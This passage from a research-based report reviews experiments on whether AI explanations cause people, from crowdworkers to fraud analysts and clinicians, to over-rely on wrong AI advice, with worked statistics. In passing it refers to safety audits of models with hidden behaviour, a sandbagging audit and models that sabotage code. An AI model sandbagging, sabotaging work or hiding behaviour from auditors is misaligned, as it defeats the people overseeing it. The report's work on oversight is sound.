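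People who did worst without the AI also deferred to it most. This is partly sensible, since someone who can't recognise a cancerous mole gains more from following a good AI than an expert does. Lay people's greater deference is a problem only when they also defer more to the AI's mistakes, as they did here.

### Other evidence about clinicians

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about visual, written and combined explanations, and found that half trusted the AI's false diagnoses. Xu's physicians were more resistant, but the difference may come from the measure, because a physician can trust a diagnosis in a survey without adopting it. The survey result also doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since half the physicians might have trusted the same diagnoses without them. But it is evidence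 against the general claim that medical training makes people immune to wrong advice.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) also studied both domain experts and lay people. The AI first identified features that a person would recognise, such as a scaly patch of skin, and derived its answer from them. Users could see these features, and some could also change a feature to see whether the answer changed. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten skin images. The 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with the AI suggesting moves.

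Across the two experiments, these explanations brought people's answers closer to the AI's without significantly improving their accuracy. People often trusted the AI more after changing a feature, and sometimes this trust was misplaced.

The experiments reveal little about whether clinicians and lay people differ. Seven of the 12 clinicians changed at least one feature, compared with 23 of the 52 lay participants who could do so, but with only 12 clinicians, the difference could easily be chance. It could also come from the task, or from the AI's accuracy, which was 70% on the skin images and about 81% or 99% for Blackjack. Every clinician saw explanations, so the expert experiment can't show what explanations added. Furby and colleagues reasonably wanted to study the method in two settings, but finding out how expertise changes the effect of explanations requires a study that holds the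 task fixed.

### Expertise in the subject and expertise in AI

All the professionals so far were experts in the subject of the decision (circuit boards, lungs or skin), and few were experts in AI. Safety researchers know a great deal about AI, including how their tools work and fail, but this may not protect them as medical training protected the physicians. Physicians have seen many melanomas, whereas a safety researcher who opens a new model has never seen that model's hidden behaviour, if it has one, and may have no hypothesis in mind when the tool suggests one.

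Subject knowledge still helps with some parts of an audit. A researcher who writes code for a living can tell whether a model has sabotaged a program without relying on a tool's report. But there may be no independent knowledge to help them interpret a pattern in the model's internal activity.

The nearest evidence on people with AI expertise comes from data scientists. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 of them use explanation tools on a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used a model whose workings can be plotted one input at a time, and the other five used SHAP, the method from the document-matching study. All 11 received a tutorial.

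The researchers had first interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into the exercise. The exercise resembles a short audit, with known flaws and a tool that might reveal them.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Gave 10% of the high earners the average age, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
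| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Most participants missed each of the flaws in the first four rows, which were the ones the tools could have exposed. The researchers had even asked directly about the inputs concerned, such as the relationship between age and income, a hint that a safety team would not get. Nearly everyone noticed that the data was outdated, but noticing this required no tool.

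Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists to check the main findings on a larger group. From both parts of the study, they concluded that data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced visualisations. Few participants could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. Participants also tended to favour deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

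This is the best reason to take the manager's worry seriously, because it concerns people who work on AI and a decision about whether to release a model. It also resembles a placebo test, since nonsensical explanations did not put people off. But all 11 data scientists had a tool, so their results can't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding flaws. They might have missed even more without one. The sample is also tiny. If 4 of 11 people notice a flaw, the true share among data scientists could be from about 11% to 69%. The participants also examined an unfamiliar model in a short session with someone else's tool, whereas safety teams have days and often build their own tools.

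Knowing about AI could even create its own weaknesses. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed people with and without an AI background videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded explorers. All three robots took the same actions, but one gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced what it was doing, and one displayed the numbers behind its choices, which were its estimates of how useful each action would be.

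Those numbers determined the robot's choices but didn't show why one action was more useful than another. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in them, and people with an AI background were more prone to over-trust them. Ehsan and colleagues suggest the groups did so for different reasons. People who work with algorithms learn to approach the world through data, and may read meaning into unexplained numbers.

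The participants rated the robots but never had to decide whether to follow one, so the result is weak evidence about reliance. The investigators in the sandbagging audit did almost the opposite of what that result would predict. They believed fluent prose over numerical warnings from probes whose false alarms they knew well. Familiarity with a particular tool may matter more than a general background in AI, although one team isn't enough to establish that.

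### Reweighting a mixed sample

Sometimes a study includes both novices and specialists, and the reader cares about a group with a different mix. Reweighting adjusts the result by taking the effect in each subgroup and averaging these effects according to the new mix:

Expected effect = (share of novices × effect on novices) + (share of specialists × effect on specialists)

Suppose, as an invented example, that an explanation raises accuracy by 4 points among novices and lowers it by 2 points among specialists. In a sample with 10% specialists, the average effect is

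0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = +3.4 points

A paper might report this as "explanations improve accuracy by 3.4 points". But a team of all specialists should expect a loss of 2 points, and a team that is half specialists should expect a gain of 1 point, less than a third of the published average.

When the subgroup effects are similar, reweighting changes little. Senoner and colleagues measured effects of 6.3 and 7.7 points for circuit boards, so the estimate for a factory where half the inspectors are as inexperienced as crowdworkers is 7.0 points.

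The calculation is simple, but it depends most on the effect among specialists, which a typical crowd sample can't estimate precisely. Suppose the study had 500 participants, half of whom saw explanations, and individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points. The margin of error on the overall effect would be about 2.6 points, which is small enough to show that the average effect is above zero. But the 50 specialists would be split into two groups of 25, so the margin on their effect would be about 8 points. The estimate of −2 could reflect anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 6.

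If only 1% of the participants were specialists, the adjustment would depend on five people, perhaps two with explanations and three without. The margin of error would be about 27 points, and one tired specialist could change the forecast for the entire team. If the sample included no specialists, the adjustment would be impossible because the study would not have measured an effect for them.

Recruiting more crowdworkers doesn't solve this, because it mainly improves the estimate for novices. Reliably detecting a 2-point effect with this much variation would take about 900 specialists per group, according to the sample-size formula in the first section.

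Extending a trend with statistical software can hide the gap. Suppose the effect of an explanation falls from 4 points among people with no experience to 3 points among people with two years. A straight line through these points gives −1 point at ten years. The real effect might fall quickly and then level off, or rise once people know enough to check the explanation. The sample includes nobody with enough experience to show which happens, so the −1 comes from the choice of a straight line.

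A more honest use of a novice-only result is to work out how different specialists would have to be for the conclusion to change. If 80% of a team are specialists and explanations help novices by 4 points, the team as a whole loses accuracy only if the effect on specialists is below −1 point:

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0

The reader can then ask whether an effect that low is plausible, given studies such as those of the physicians and the data scientists. This shows how much the decision depends on something nobody has measured, though it doesn't produce a forecast.

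Reweighting also requires researchers to have recorded the relevant trait. Peters and Carman found that studies of lay users often don't report asking about technical background. Even when researchers ask, a "specialist" on a crowd platform may be someone who took one programming course and may respond differently from a safety researcher. Reweighting also can't correct for differences between the proxy task and the real one.

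### Inattention and excluded participants

Many crowdworkers don't try to do the task, though the comparisons so far have assumed that they do. Senoner and colleagues kept 430 of the 861 people who started their crowd experiment, according to their supplement. Of the rest, 117 didn't complete the study, 152 failed the tutorial and 92 ran out of time. Nearly all of the remaining 70 had approved all 200 boards, which is a quick way to collect the $5 base payment. Everyone in the sample already had an approval rating above 95% on the platform.

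The professionals were far more reliable than the crowdworkers. Researchers kept 48 of the 56 factory workers, all of whom had passed the tutorial, and 113 of the 122 radiologists who started. A comparison between the two groups therefore often includes only the more careful half of the crowdworkers but nearly all of the professionals.

Excluding people in this way can be sensible, particularly when the researchers set the rules in advance, as they did here. Staff who inspect products for a living don't approve everything to finish early, so removing crowdworkers who do makes the sample more like the staff. However, the result no longer describes crowdworkers in general. It also matters whether similar numbers dropped out with and without explanations, because if an explanation led the weakest participants to drop out, it would seem to improve accuracy. In the crowd experiment the numbers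 were close. In the factory, five of the six workers who ran out of time had no heatmap, but including all the excluded workers still gave a gain of about 8 points.

Carelessness that gets past the checks distorts results in a predictable way. Take an invented experiment in which attentive people follow 30% of wrong advice without explanations and 40% with them. Now suppose that a fifth of the participants simply copy the AI's answer every time. The measured rates become

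Without explanations: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100% = 44%

With explanations: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100% = 52%

The copiers make overreliance look more common than it is among attentive people, but they shrink the measured effect of explanations from 10 points to 8. A careless sample will therefore exaggerate the manager's claim if it is about how often people follow wrong advice, and understate it if it is about how much explanations add. Participants who answer at random also shrink the measured effect of explanations, but they don't look as if they trust the AI.

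### Crowdworkers who use language models

Participants can now also hand the task to an AI. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. The share may be lower in an experiment where people click on photographs, because summarising is dull work that a chatbot does well. But participants have much the same incentive to use AI in both cases, and current models can process photographs too.

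The usual defence is an attention check, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent he had built to fill in surveys passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. These checks were designed to catch people who answer without reading the question, but a language model processes the whole question before it answers.

In an XAI study, a participant who shows the photograph to a chatbot gets a second opinion that the experimenter doesn't know about. If the chatbot is right where the study's AI is wrong, the participant will reject the wrong advice, and overreliance will look rarer than it is among people working alone. If both make the same mistake, overreliance will look more common. The participant may also never read the explanation, in which case the experiment will underestimate its effect. Written answers about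 why someone trusted the AI are even less reliable, because a chatbot can invent a plausible reason.

The date of a crowd study is therefore worth checking. Senoner and colleagues collected their crowd data in July 2021, before the public had chatbots that could inspect a circuit board, so their data include careless answers but almost certainly no chatbot answers. A similar experiment run online in 2026 would need stronger safeguards, such as supervised sessions or a record of what participants typed and pasted.

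Professional samples need checking too. The factory workers did the inspection on site, where the researchers could see who was taking part. The radiologists were recruited through a company, worked online, and confirmed their own speciality before they began. That procedure is reasonable for doctors, who have a professional record, but a question on a web form would be much weaker proof of who had answered in a study of safety researchers, whose job has no licence or register.

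## Checking the working conditions: two studies of the same fraud analysts

Recruiting professionals doesn't make an experiment realistic if they work under conditions they would never meet in their jobs. Two experiments on explanations for fraud detection show how much these conditions can matter. Both involved the same three analysts, online retailer and explanation methods, but the researchers reached different conclusions.

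The retailer's AI model scores each card order for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system approves orders that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, and analysts review the ones in between. The analysts mostly see the orders the model is least sure about.

### The first study

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues had the analysts approve or reject past orders in three stages. The analysts saw only the order details in the first stage, the model's score as well in the second, and an explanation of the score as well in the third. Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, such as the time since the customer's last purchase. The explanation methods were LIME, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP.

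| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

Jesus and colleagues reported that analysts were 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but most accurate when they saw nothing from the model. The gain from explanations was not statistically significant. However, the researchers had chosen sample sizes to detect differences of about 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of this size.

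### What changed in the second study

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports a second study, in which the same three analysts reviewed orders they hadn't seen before. The team, which included several of the first study's researchers, changed the experiment to look more like the analysts' job.

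| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of good decisions | Accuracy and error rates | Money lost through mistakes |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
| Orders per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
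| Questions about each decision | Only after explanations | In every condition |

The placebo explanations, which test whether content matters, included details such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

### How the fraud rate changes the meaning of a rejection

The share of cases that are fraudulent is the base rate. It affects how often a rejection is right, even if the analysts' skill stays the same:

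P(fraud, given rejection) = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, t is the share of fraud the analysts catch, and f is the share of honest orders they block. In the second study, analysts who saw the score without an explanation caught 49.3% of fraud and blocked 12% of honest orders. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 orders.

| | 50% fraud | 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders rejected | 247 | 74 |
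| Honest orders rejected | 60 | 102 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 80% | 42% |

At the retailer's actual fraud rate, most blocked customers are honest, though someone who read only the 80% figure would expect four in five to be criminals.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance when fraud is rare. At a 15% fraud rate, approving every order gives 85% accuracy. The analysts in the second study never exceeded 83.2%, so on accuracy alone, approving every order would be better than relying on their reviews.

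### Counting mistakes in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues avoided this problem with a measure they call percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

Regret = [(β + δλ) × value of honest orders blocked + α × value of frauds approved] / [(1 + λ) × value of all honest orders]

The researchers estimated the four parameters from the retailer's data and from conversations with the analysts:

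- λ = 3: a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current order.
- β = 0.5: half of the customers whose order is blocked don't complete the purchase another way.
- δ = 0.1: a tenth of them never come back.
- α = 3: approving a fraud costs three times the order's value, including card companies' penalties and the further fraud that lax checks attract.

The paper gives α as −3, but in the printed formula a negative weight would make every missed fraud count as a gain. In the appendix to their 2022 preprint, the researchers describe α as a penalty of three times the order's value, so it has to enter the formula as +3.

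Suppose an analyst reviews 17 honest orders and 3 fraudulent ones, each worth $100. Perfect decisions would earn 17 × $400, or $6,800. Approving one fraud costs $300, and blocking one honest order costs $100 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 3), or $80.

| Decisions | Accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| One fraud approved, the rest correct | 95% | $300 / $6,800 = 4.4% |
| One honest order blocked, the rest correct | 95% | $80 / $6,800 = 1.2% |
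| Every order approved | 85% | $900 / $6,800 = 13.2% |

The first two analysts are equally accurate, but one costs the retailer almost four times as much as the other. With these weights, rejecting an order is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 0.8 / 3.8, or about 21%. Only 42% of the analysts' rejections were right, but that is well above 21%, so the rejections were worthwhile on average.

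### Results of the second study

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per order | Fraud caught | Honest orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 79.2 | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 38.4% | 10.6% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 38.7% | 8.0% |
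| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 29.9% | 9.5% |

Explanations did not detectably improve the analysts' decisions. Regret was slightly higher with all three methods than with the score alone, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers also tried other parameter values, including α from 1 to 6, and found no significant difference with any combination.

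The explanations may still have had an effect. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, calculated margins of error for the same data. Together, these margins suggest that SHAP could have lowered regret by as much as 2.4 points or raised it by as much as 3.4. A reduction of 2.4 points would save the retailer about a quarter of its losses from wrong decisions, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

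Each condition used different orders, so LIME's poor result may be bad luck. Martin and colleagues calculated that the fraud model, deciding alone, would have lost 16.4% on the orders that came with LIME, 13.3% on those that came with the score alone, and 10% to 11% on those that came with SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Because the model would have lost less on the SHAP and TreeInterpreter orders, the lack of improvement with those two methods is a little more discouraging.

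The analysts took about 16 seconds longer per order with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. LIME added about 6 seconds, which could be due to chance. These times include ten minutes added for every order the analyst escalated. With SHAP they escalated 3.2% of orders, up from 2.2%, and that one-point difference accounts for 6 of the 16 seconds. At least some analysts also checked the explanations against the order details, which they might not have time for at work, so the slowdown in daily use could be smaller.

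The analysts were more confident with explanations, but their decisions didn't detectably improve, which is the pattern the manager fears. They gave the top confidence rating, "I'm sure", to 24% of decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Only the increases with TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant.

The analysts' confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone when they saw placebo explanations, and they rated the available information as worse than when they had no explanation. They could evidently tell plausible explanations from nonsense. But they lost about the same amount of money with both, so an explanation can pass an expert's plausibility check without being useful.

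The explanations may have contained little about fraud that the order details and score didn't already convey. A simulation by Martin and colleagues suggests this. They trained machine learning models to detect fraud from the same information the analysts had, and the models did no better with explanations than without them. An explanation could still help a person by directing their attention, which this kind of simulation doesn't capture.

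### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' conclusions differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they call theirs drastically different from the earlier one. They describe the accuracy gain in the first study as statistically significant, but it was not and might have been chance. The second study detected no gain. The clearer reversal is in the effect of the model's score, which lowered the analysts' accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by about 6 in the second.

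The arithmetic effect of the artificial fraud rate, the most obvious flaw in the first study, can't alone explain the difference between the two studies. If the analysts had caught and blocked the same shares of orders as in the first study, but with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 72% with the score alone and 78% to 80% with explanations, so explanations would still have looked helpful. Measuring money instead of accuracy doesn't remove the gain either. With orders of equal value, regret would have been about 14% with the score alone and 11.5% to 12.4% with explanations.

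So the analysts must have behaved differently, or chance played a part. The largest change was when they saw the score alone. They caught 25% of fraud in the first study and 49% in the second. The first figure comes from only about 100 fraudulent orders. If it was unusually low by chance, the explanations would have looked good by comparison.

Behaviour could also have changed for several reasons. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who are used to little fraud may do worse when half the orders are fraudulent. The analysts could also escalate doubtful orders, and they had already used all three kinds of explanation in the first study. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell which change mattered. Separating the effects would take experiments that change one thing at a time, such as the fraud rate.

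The analysts' opinions of the methods also changed between the two studies. In the first, they rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly, perhaps because the same feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations. In the second, they were most confident with LIME and rated its quality of information highest. The questions differed, but the ranking changed among the same three analysts, so it is a poor basis for choosing a tool for anyone else.

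### Limits of the second study

The three analysts were all the staff the retailer had available for this work, but they are a tiny sample of fraud analysts in general, however many orders each of them reviewed.

Interviews also showed that the three analysts used the explanations differently, so an average across them may not describe any one of them. One used the explanations to find data worth checking, as long as they fitted past experience. Another stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, which made the work faster. The third read them carefully and double-checked them.

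All the analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice could have affected the comparisons. Practice is unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because the score-only stage came before the explanations and practice should have made the analysts faster. But SHAP was the first explanation they saw, and the placebos came last. Some of SHAP's extra time may be due to its novelty, and the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos.

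The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment. In their normal work, they are told how well they are doing and which orders they got wrong, and with that feedback they might have learned when an explanation was worth reading. This limitation is serious for a retailer but matters less for a safety team, which often works without feedback too.

One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than live work because they had fewer orders to review in the time available. The setting was therefore still easier than the real job, even after the improvements.

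### The sleep scorers

Kraft and colleagues' study of eight sleep professionals found a more favourable result for explanations, but that result also depends on the measure and the conditions. The main result was a gain of about 30% from explanations when the scorers used the AI to review awakenings they had already marked.

That figure compares the scorers' performance with the AI's. It is based on the F1 score, which combines the share of real awakenings found with the share of marks that were correct.

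| Review of a first pass | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answers only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Answers and explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The scorers' own F1 score was only about 13% higher with explanations. The rest of the 30% comes from the AI's lower score on the recording used in that condition. Every scorer reviewed the same recording with explanations and the same second recording without them, so differences between the recordings could have produced part of the difference in scores. The fraud study had the opposite weakness, with hundreds of orders per condition but only three people.

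Kraft and colleagues also graded the scorers against two sets of correct answers. Scorers improved from 0.42 without AI to 0.56 with it when graded against the labels used to train the AI. They scored 0.57 with or without AI when graded against a consensus of those labels and their own unaided marks. The AI may therefore have led scorers to mark recordings as it does, which is useful only if a clinic wants them marked that way.

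Doctors mostly use the number of awakenings per hour, which matters to them as money matters to the retailer. Explanations made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of the total count, but counts were more accurate when scorers worked through a recording themselves before consulting the AI.

As in the fraud study, explanations slowed people down and made them feel better about the system. The median review took 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without, and average trust rose from 7.3 to 8.8 out of 10. One scorer, who estimated that the AI had marked 95% of awakenings correctly, accepted so many of its suggestions that false alarms, measured against the consensus, rose from 156 to 236.

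The conditions probably favoured the explanations, because a moderator watched each session through screen sharing and the protocol required participants to engage with them. A scorer with a waiting list might skip the explanations, as people seem to have done in the meal experiments.

### Asking professionals what is missing

Participants can often spot unrealistic conditions that the researchers overlooked. Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from photographs with an AI's help. One senior clinician told them, "We don't actually work this way," and listed information missing from the photographs, such as the patient's age, smoking and braces.

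The specialists also said they would consult an AI mainly about difficult cases, rather than on a rapid series of images. Turchi and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that an unbroken series can make people complacent. If so, some of the overreliance in published experiments comes from their pace. Their study is too small to test this, but the interviews required few resources and revealed problems that accuracy scores would not have shown.

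### When failures are rare

Safety teams look for failures that are probably much rarer than card fraud, yet in the blind audits two or three of every five models were bad. Suppose one model in a hundred has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and a team matches the analysts' rates on orders, catching 49.3% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagging 12% of the harmless ones. Only about 4% of its flags would be right. Acting on a flag would still be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model did more than about 24 times as much harm as holding back a harmless one. Before applying a study of explanations to its own work, a team should recalculate the results with its own estimates of how common failures are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. It should also check whether participants could ask for more time or a second opinion, as its own members can.

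## Checking the stakes: incentives and decisions with real consequences

The fraud analysts reviewed past orders, so their mistakes cost the retailer nothing. A crowdworker who follows wrong advice may lose a 25-cent bonus, but a safety team that does the same may release a dangerous model. The manager could argue from this difference that the team will be more careful than crowdworkers, or that pressure will make it rely more on its tools.

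### Why higher stakes could help or hurt

Checking advice takes effort, and people should be more willing to make it when a mistake is expensive. In the simplest model, someone checks when

e × d × L > k

Checking advice is worthwhile when e × d × L > k, where e is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking would catch the mistake, L is the loss from a mistake, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, checking catches half the mistakes, and checking takes a minute worth 20 cents. Checking is then worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than $2. A crowdworker with 25 cents at stake does better to accept the advice, while a safety researcher, who has more than $2 at stake, should check it.

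The model also shows that high stakes may not be enough to justify checking a very good tool. If the advice is wrong only 1% of the time, a mistake has to cost more than $40 before checking is worthwhile. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research with a similar finding about employees. The pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer, so an organisation may accept occasional failures even when human checking would give better results.

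Other features of high-stakes work could make people defer more. Stress and a heavy workload leave less attention for checking, and accountability can make it safer to follow a tool than to overrule it. Suppose an employee expects three times as much blame for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly following it. If r is that ratio and p is the chance that the AI is wrong, the employee minimises expected blame by overruling only when

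p > r / (1 + r)

With r = 3, the employee follows the AI unless it is more than 75% likely to be wrong. A written explanation may add to this effect by giving the employee a justification to quote later. But if the organisation mostly blames people who accept a false all-clear, r is below 1 and accountability makes the employee more sceptical of the AI. The effect of higher stakes therefore depends on which mistakes have serious consequences and who bears them.

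### Experiments that vary the reward

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had online participants solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. They varied the bonus for a correct answer and the effort needed to check the AI's answer. Participants relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was larger, and also when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze.

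Some earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because checking them was hard. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes one in which people answered reading comprehension questions with an AI's help. Checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the task unaided, and people accepted the AI's answer.

Larger payments may not improve performance much if people can't see what they are getting wrong. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that reliably produce errors, such as ignoring base rates or letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Some students earned nothing for correct answers, some earned ordinary laboratory payments, and some could earn more than a month's income. The largest payments led students to spend about 40% longer on the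 problems, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all.

None of those problems involved AI, so the result is indirect evidence about explanations. It fits with the maze experiments if rewards mainly increase effort, and effort helps only when people have a way to check. People can check a suggested maze route by tracing it, but a tool's claim about a model's internal activity is much harder to check.

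### Medical students paid for accuracy

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, paid 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to work through 15 cases each (3,855 decisions in total). For each case, the students had to choose the right drug from five options, a task the paper calls diagnosis. They divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then revise their answer. Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw written reasons for it.

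The payment used a quadratic scoring rule, a relative of the Brier score. People earn the most on average under such a rule by reporting what they really believe, so the students had a reason not to overstate or understate their confidence. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without its help.

Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Weighted by how often each happened, the overall effect was positive:

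0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points

Given these effects, explanations improve accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 44% of the time. Khanna and colleagues emphasise the harm and argue for withholding some explanations. But on these figures, a hospital that had to show either all explanations or none would do better to show them all.

The harm from wrong advice is still informative. The students had money at stake and had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which should have limited the harm. Yet when the AI was wrong, explanations raised their average certainty from 84.0% to 88.6%, which is the overconfidence the manager fears.

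Telling students how likely the AI was to be right didn't protect them either. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points if it gave a single recommendation and by 6.6 points if it gave its top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanations removed the doubt that the probabilities should have created.

The average also doesn't show that explanations may have left one group slightly worse off overall. Students who were competent and suitably unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and gained 3.6 points, apparently when it was right.

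The study shows that overreliance can persist despite a modest incentive, but it doesn't test whether raising the stakes changes reliance, since it had no unpaid group and no group with much larger payments. The participants were students, though the paper often calls them physicians, and no patient would take the drug they chose.

Khanna and colleagues extrapolate much further than this. They assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, and estimate that explaining every recommendation would be worth $1.82 billion a year. With those inputs, a gain of 3.3 points would be worth about $182 billion, so the estimate either contains a mistake or depends on a further assumption. Either way, it applies the behaviour of students at one hospital to doctors worldwide.

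### A bonus that discourages looking

An incentive can also change which information people want. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender that was issuing real $10,000 loans. An AI had classified one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see this prediction and, in many conditions, whether to see an explanation of it.

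Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants in Chan's experiment chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Chan randomly assigned some participants to earn a bonus that depended on repayment, while the others' pay didn't depend on it. Those with the bonus were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those without the bonus.

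Participants seem to have avoided explanations because of what they might reveal. When explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being non-white or female, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. Someone who wanted the bonus could avoid that conflict by not looking. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, so participants weren't just trying to save time.

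Skipping an explanation isn't the same as overreliance, because the AI's prediction about repayment could be correct even if it was unfair. The study also doesn't show how loan officers behave at work, because its participants were only playing the role.

The conflict of interest may carry over to safety researchers. If a researcher's bonus depended on releasing a model on time, they might prefer a reassuring score to an explanation that could delay the release. A researcher whose job is to find problems would have the opposite motive, so the size of the stakes matters less here than what the organisation rewards. An experiment that shows everyone the explanation can't detect whether people would choose to open it.

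A second experiment removed the conflict over fairness and found another reason that people neglect explanations. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They were then told, for free, that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

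This information should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the high-risk label, participants now knew that the AI had probably misjudged the applicant. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenters guided them through the logic, and then by 23.7%. People may therefore fail to seek an explanation when their own knowledge would let them use it to catch a mistake.

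### Screening real proposals at MIT Solve

Field experiments can add real work to the comparison. MIT Solve runs competitions for social ventures and has to reject about half of the applications at the first stage. For *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 real applications to MIT Solve's 2024 health competition. The participants made 3,002 decisions. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each application.

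Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, AI recommendations alone, and recommendations with written reasons of about 200 words. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application.

| | No AI | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when the AI recommended failing | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
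| Applications passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The advice raised agreement by 19 points, and the reasons raised it by only 2 more. The reasons mattered mainly when the AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds, such as the quality of the application. In those cases, advice alone made screeners 20 points more likely to reject, and advice with reasons made them 32 points more likely. For objective criteria, such as whether the venture had a prototype, the reasons made no detectable difference.

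Agreement doesn't show whether the decisions were good, and the project's findings on that have changed between versions.

| Version | Reported quality of decisions |
|---|---|
| 2024 working paper | Advice alone beat both no AI and advice with reasons, in a supplementary analysis |
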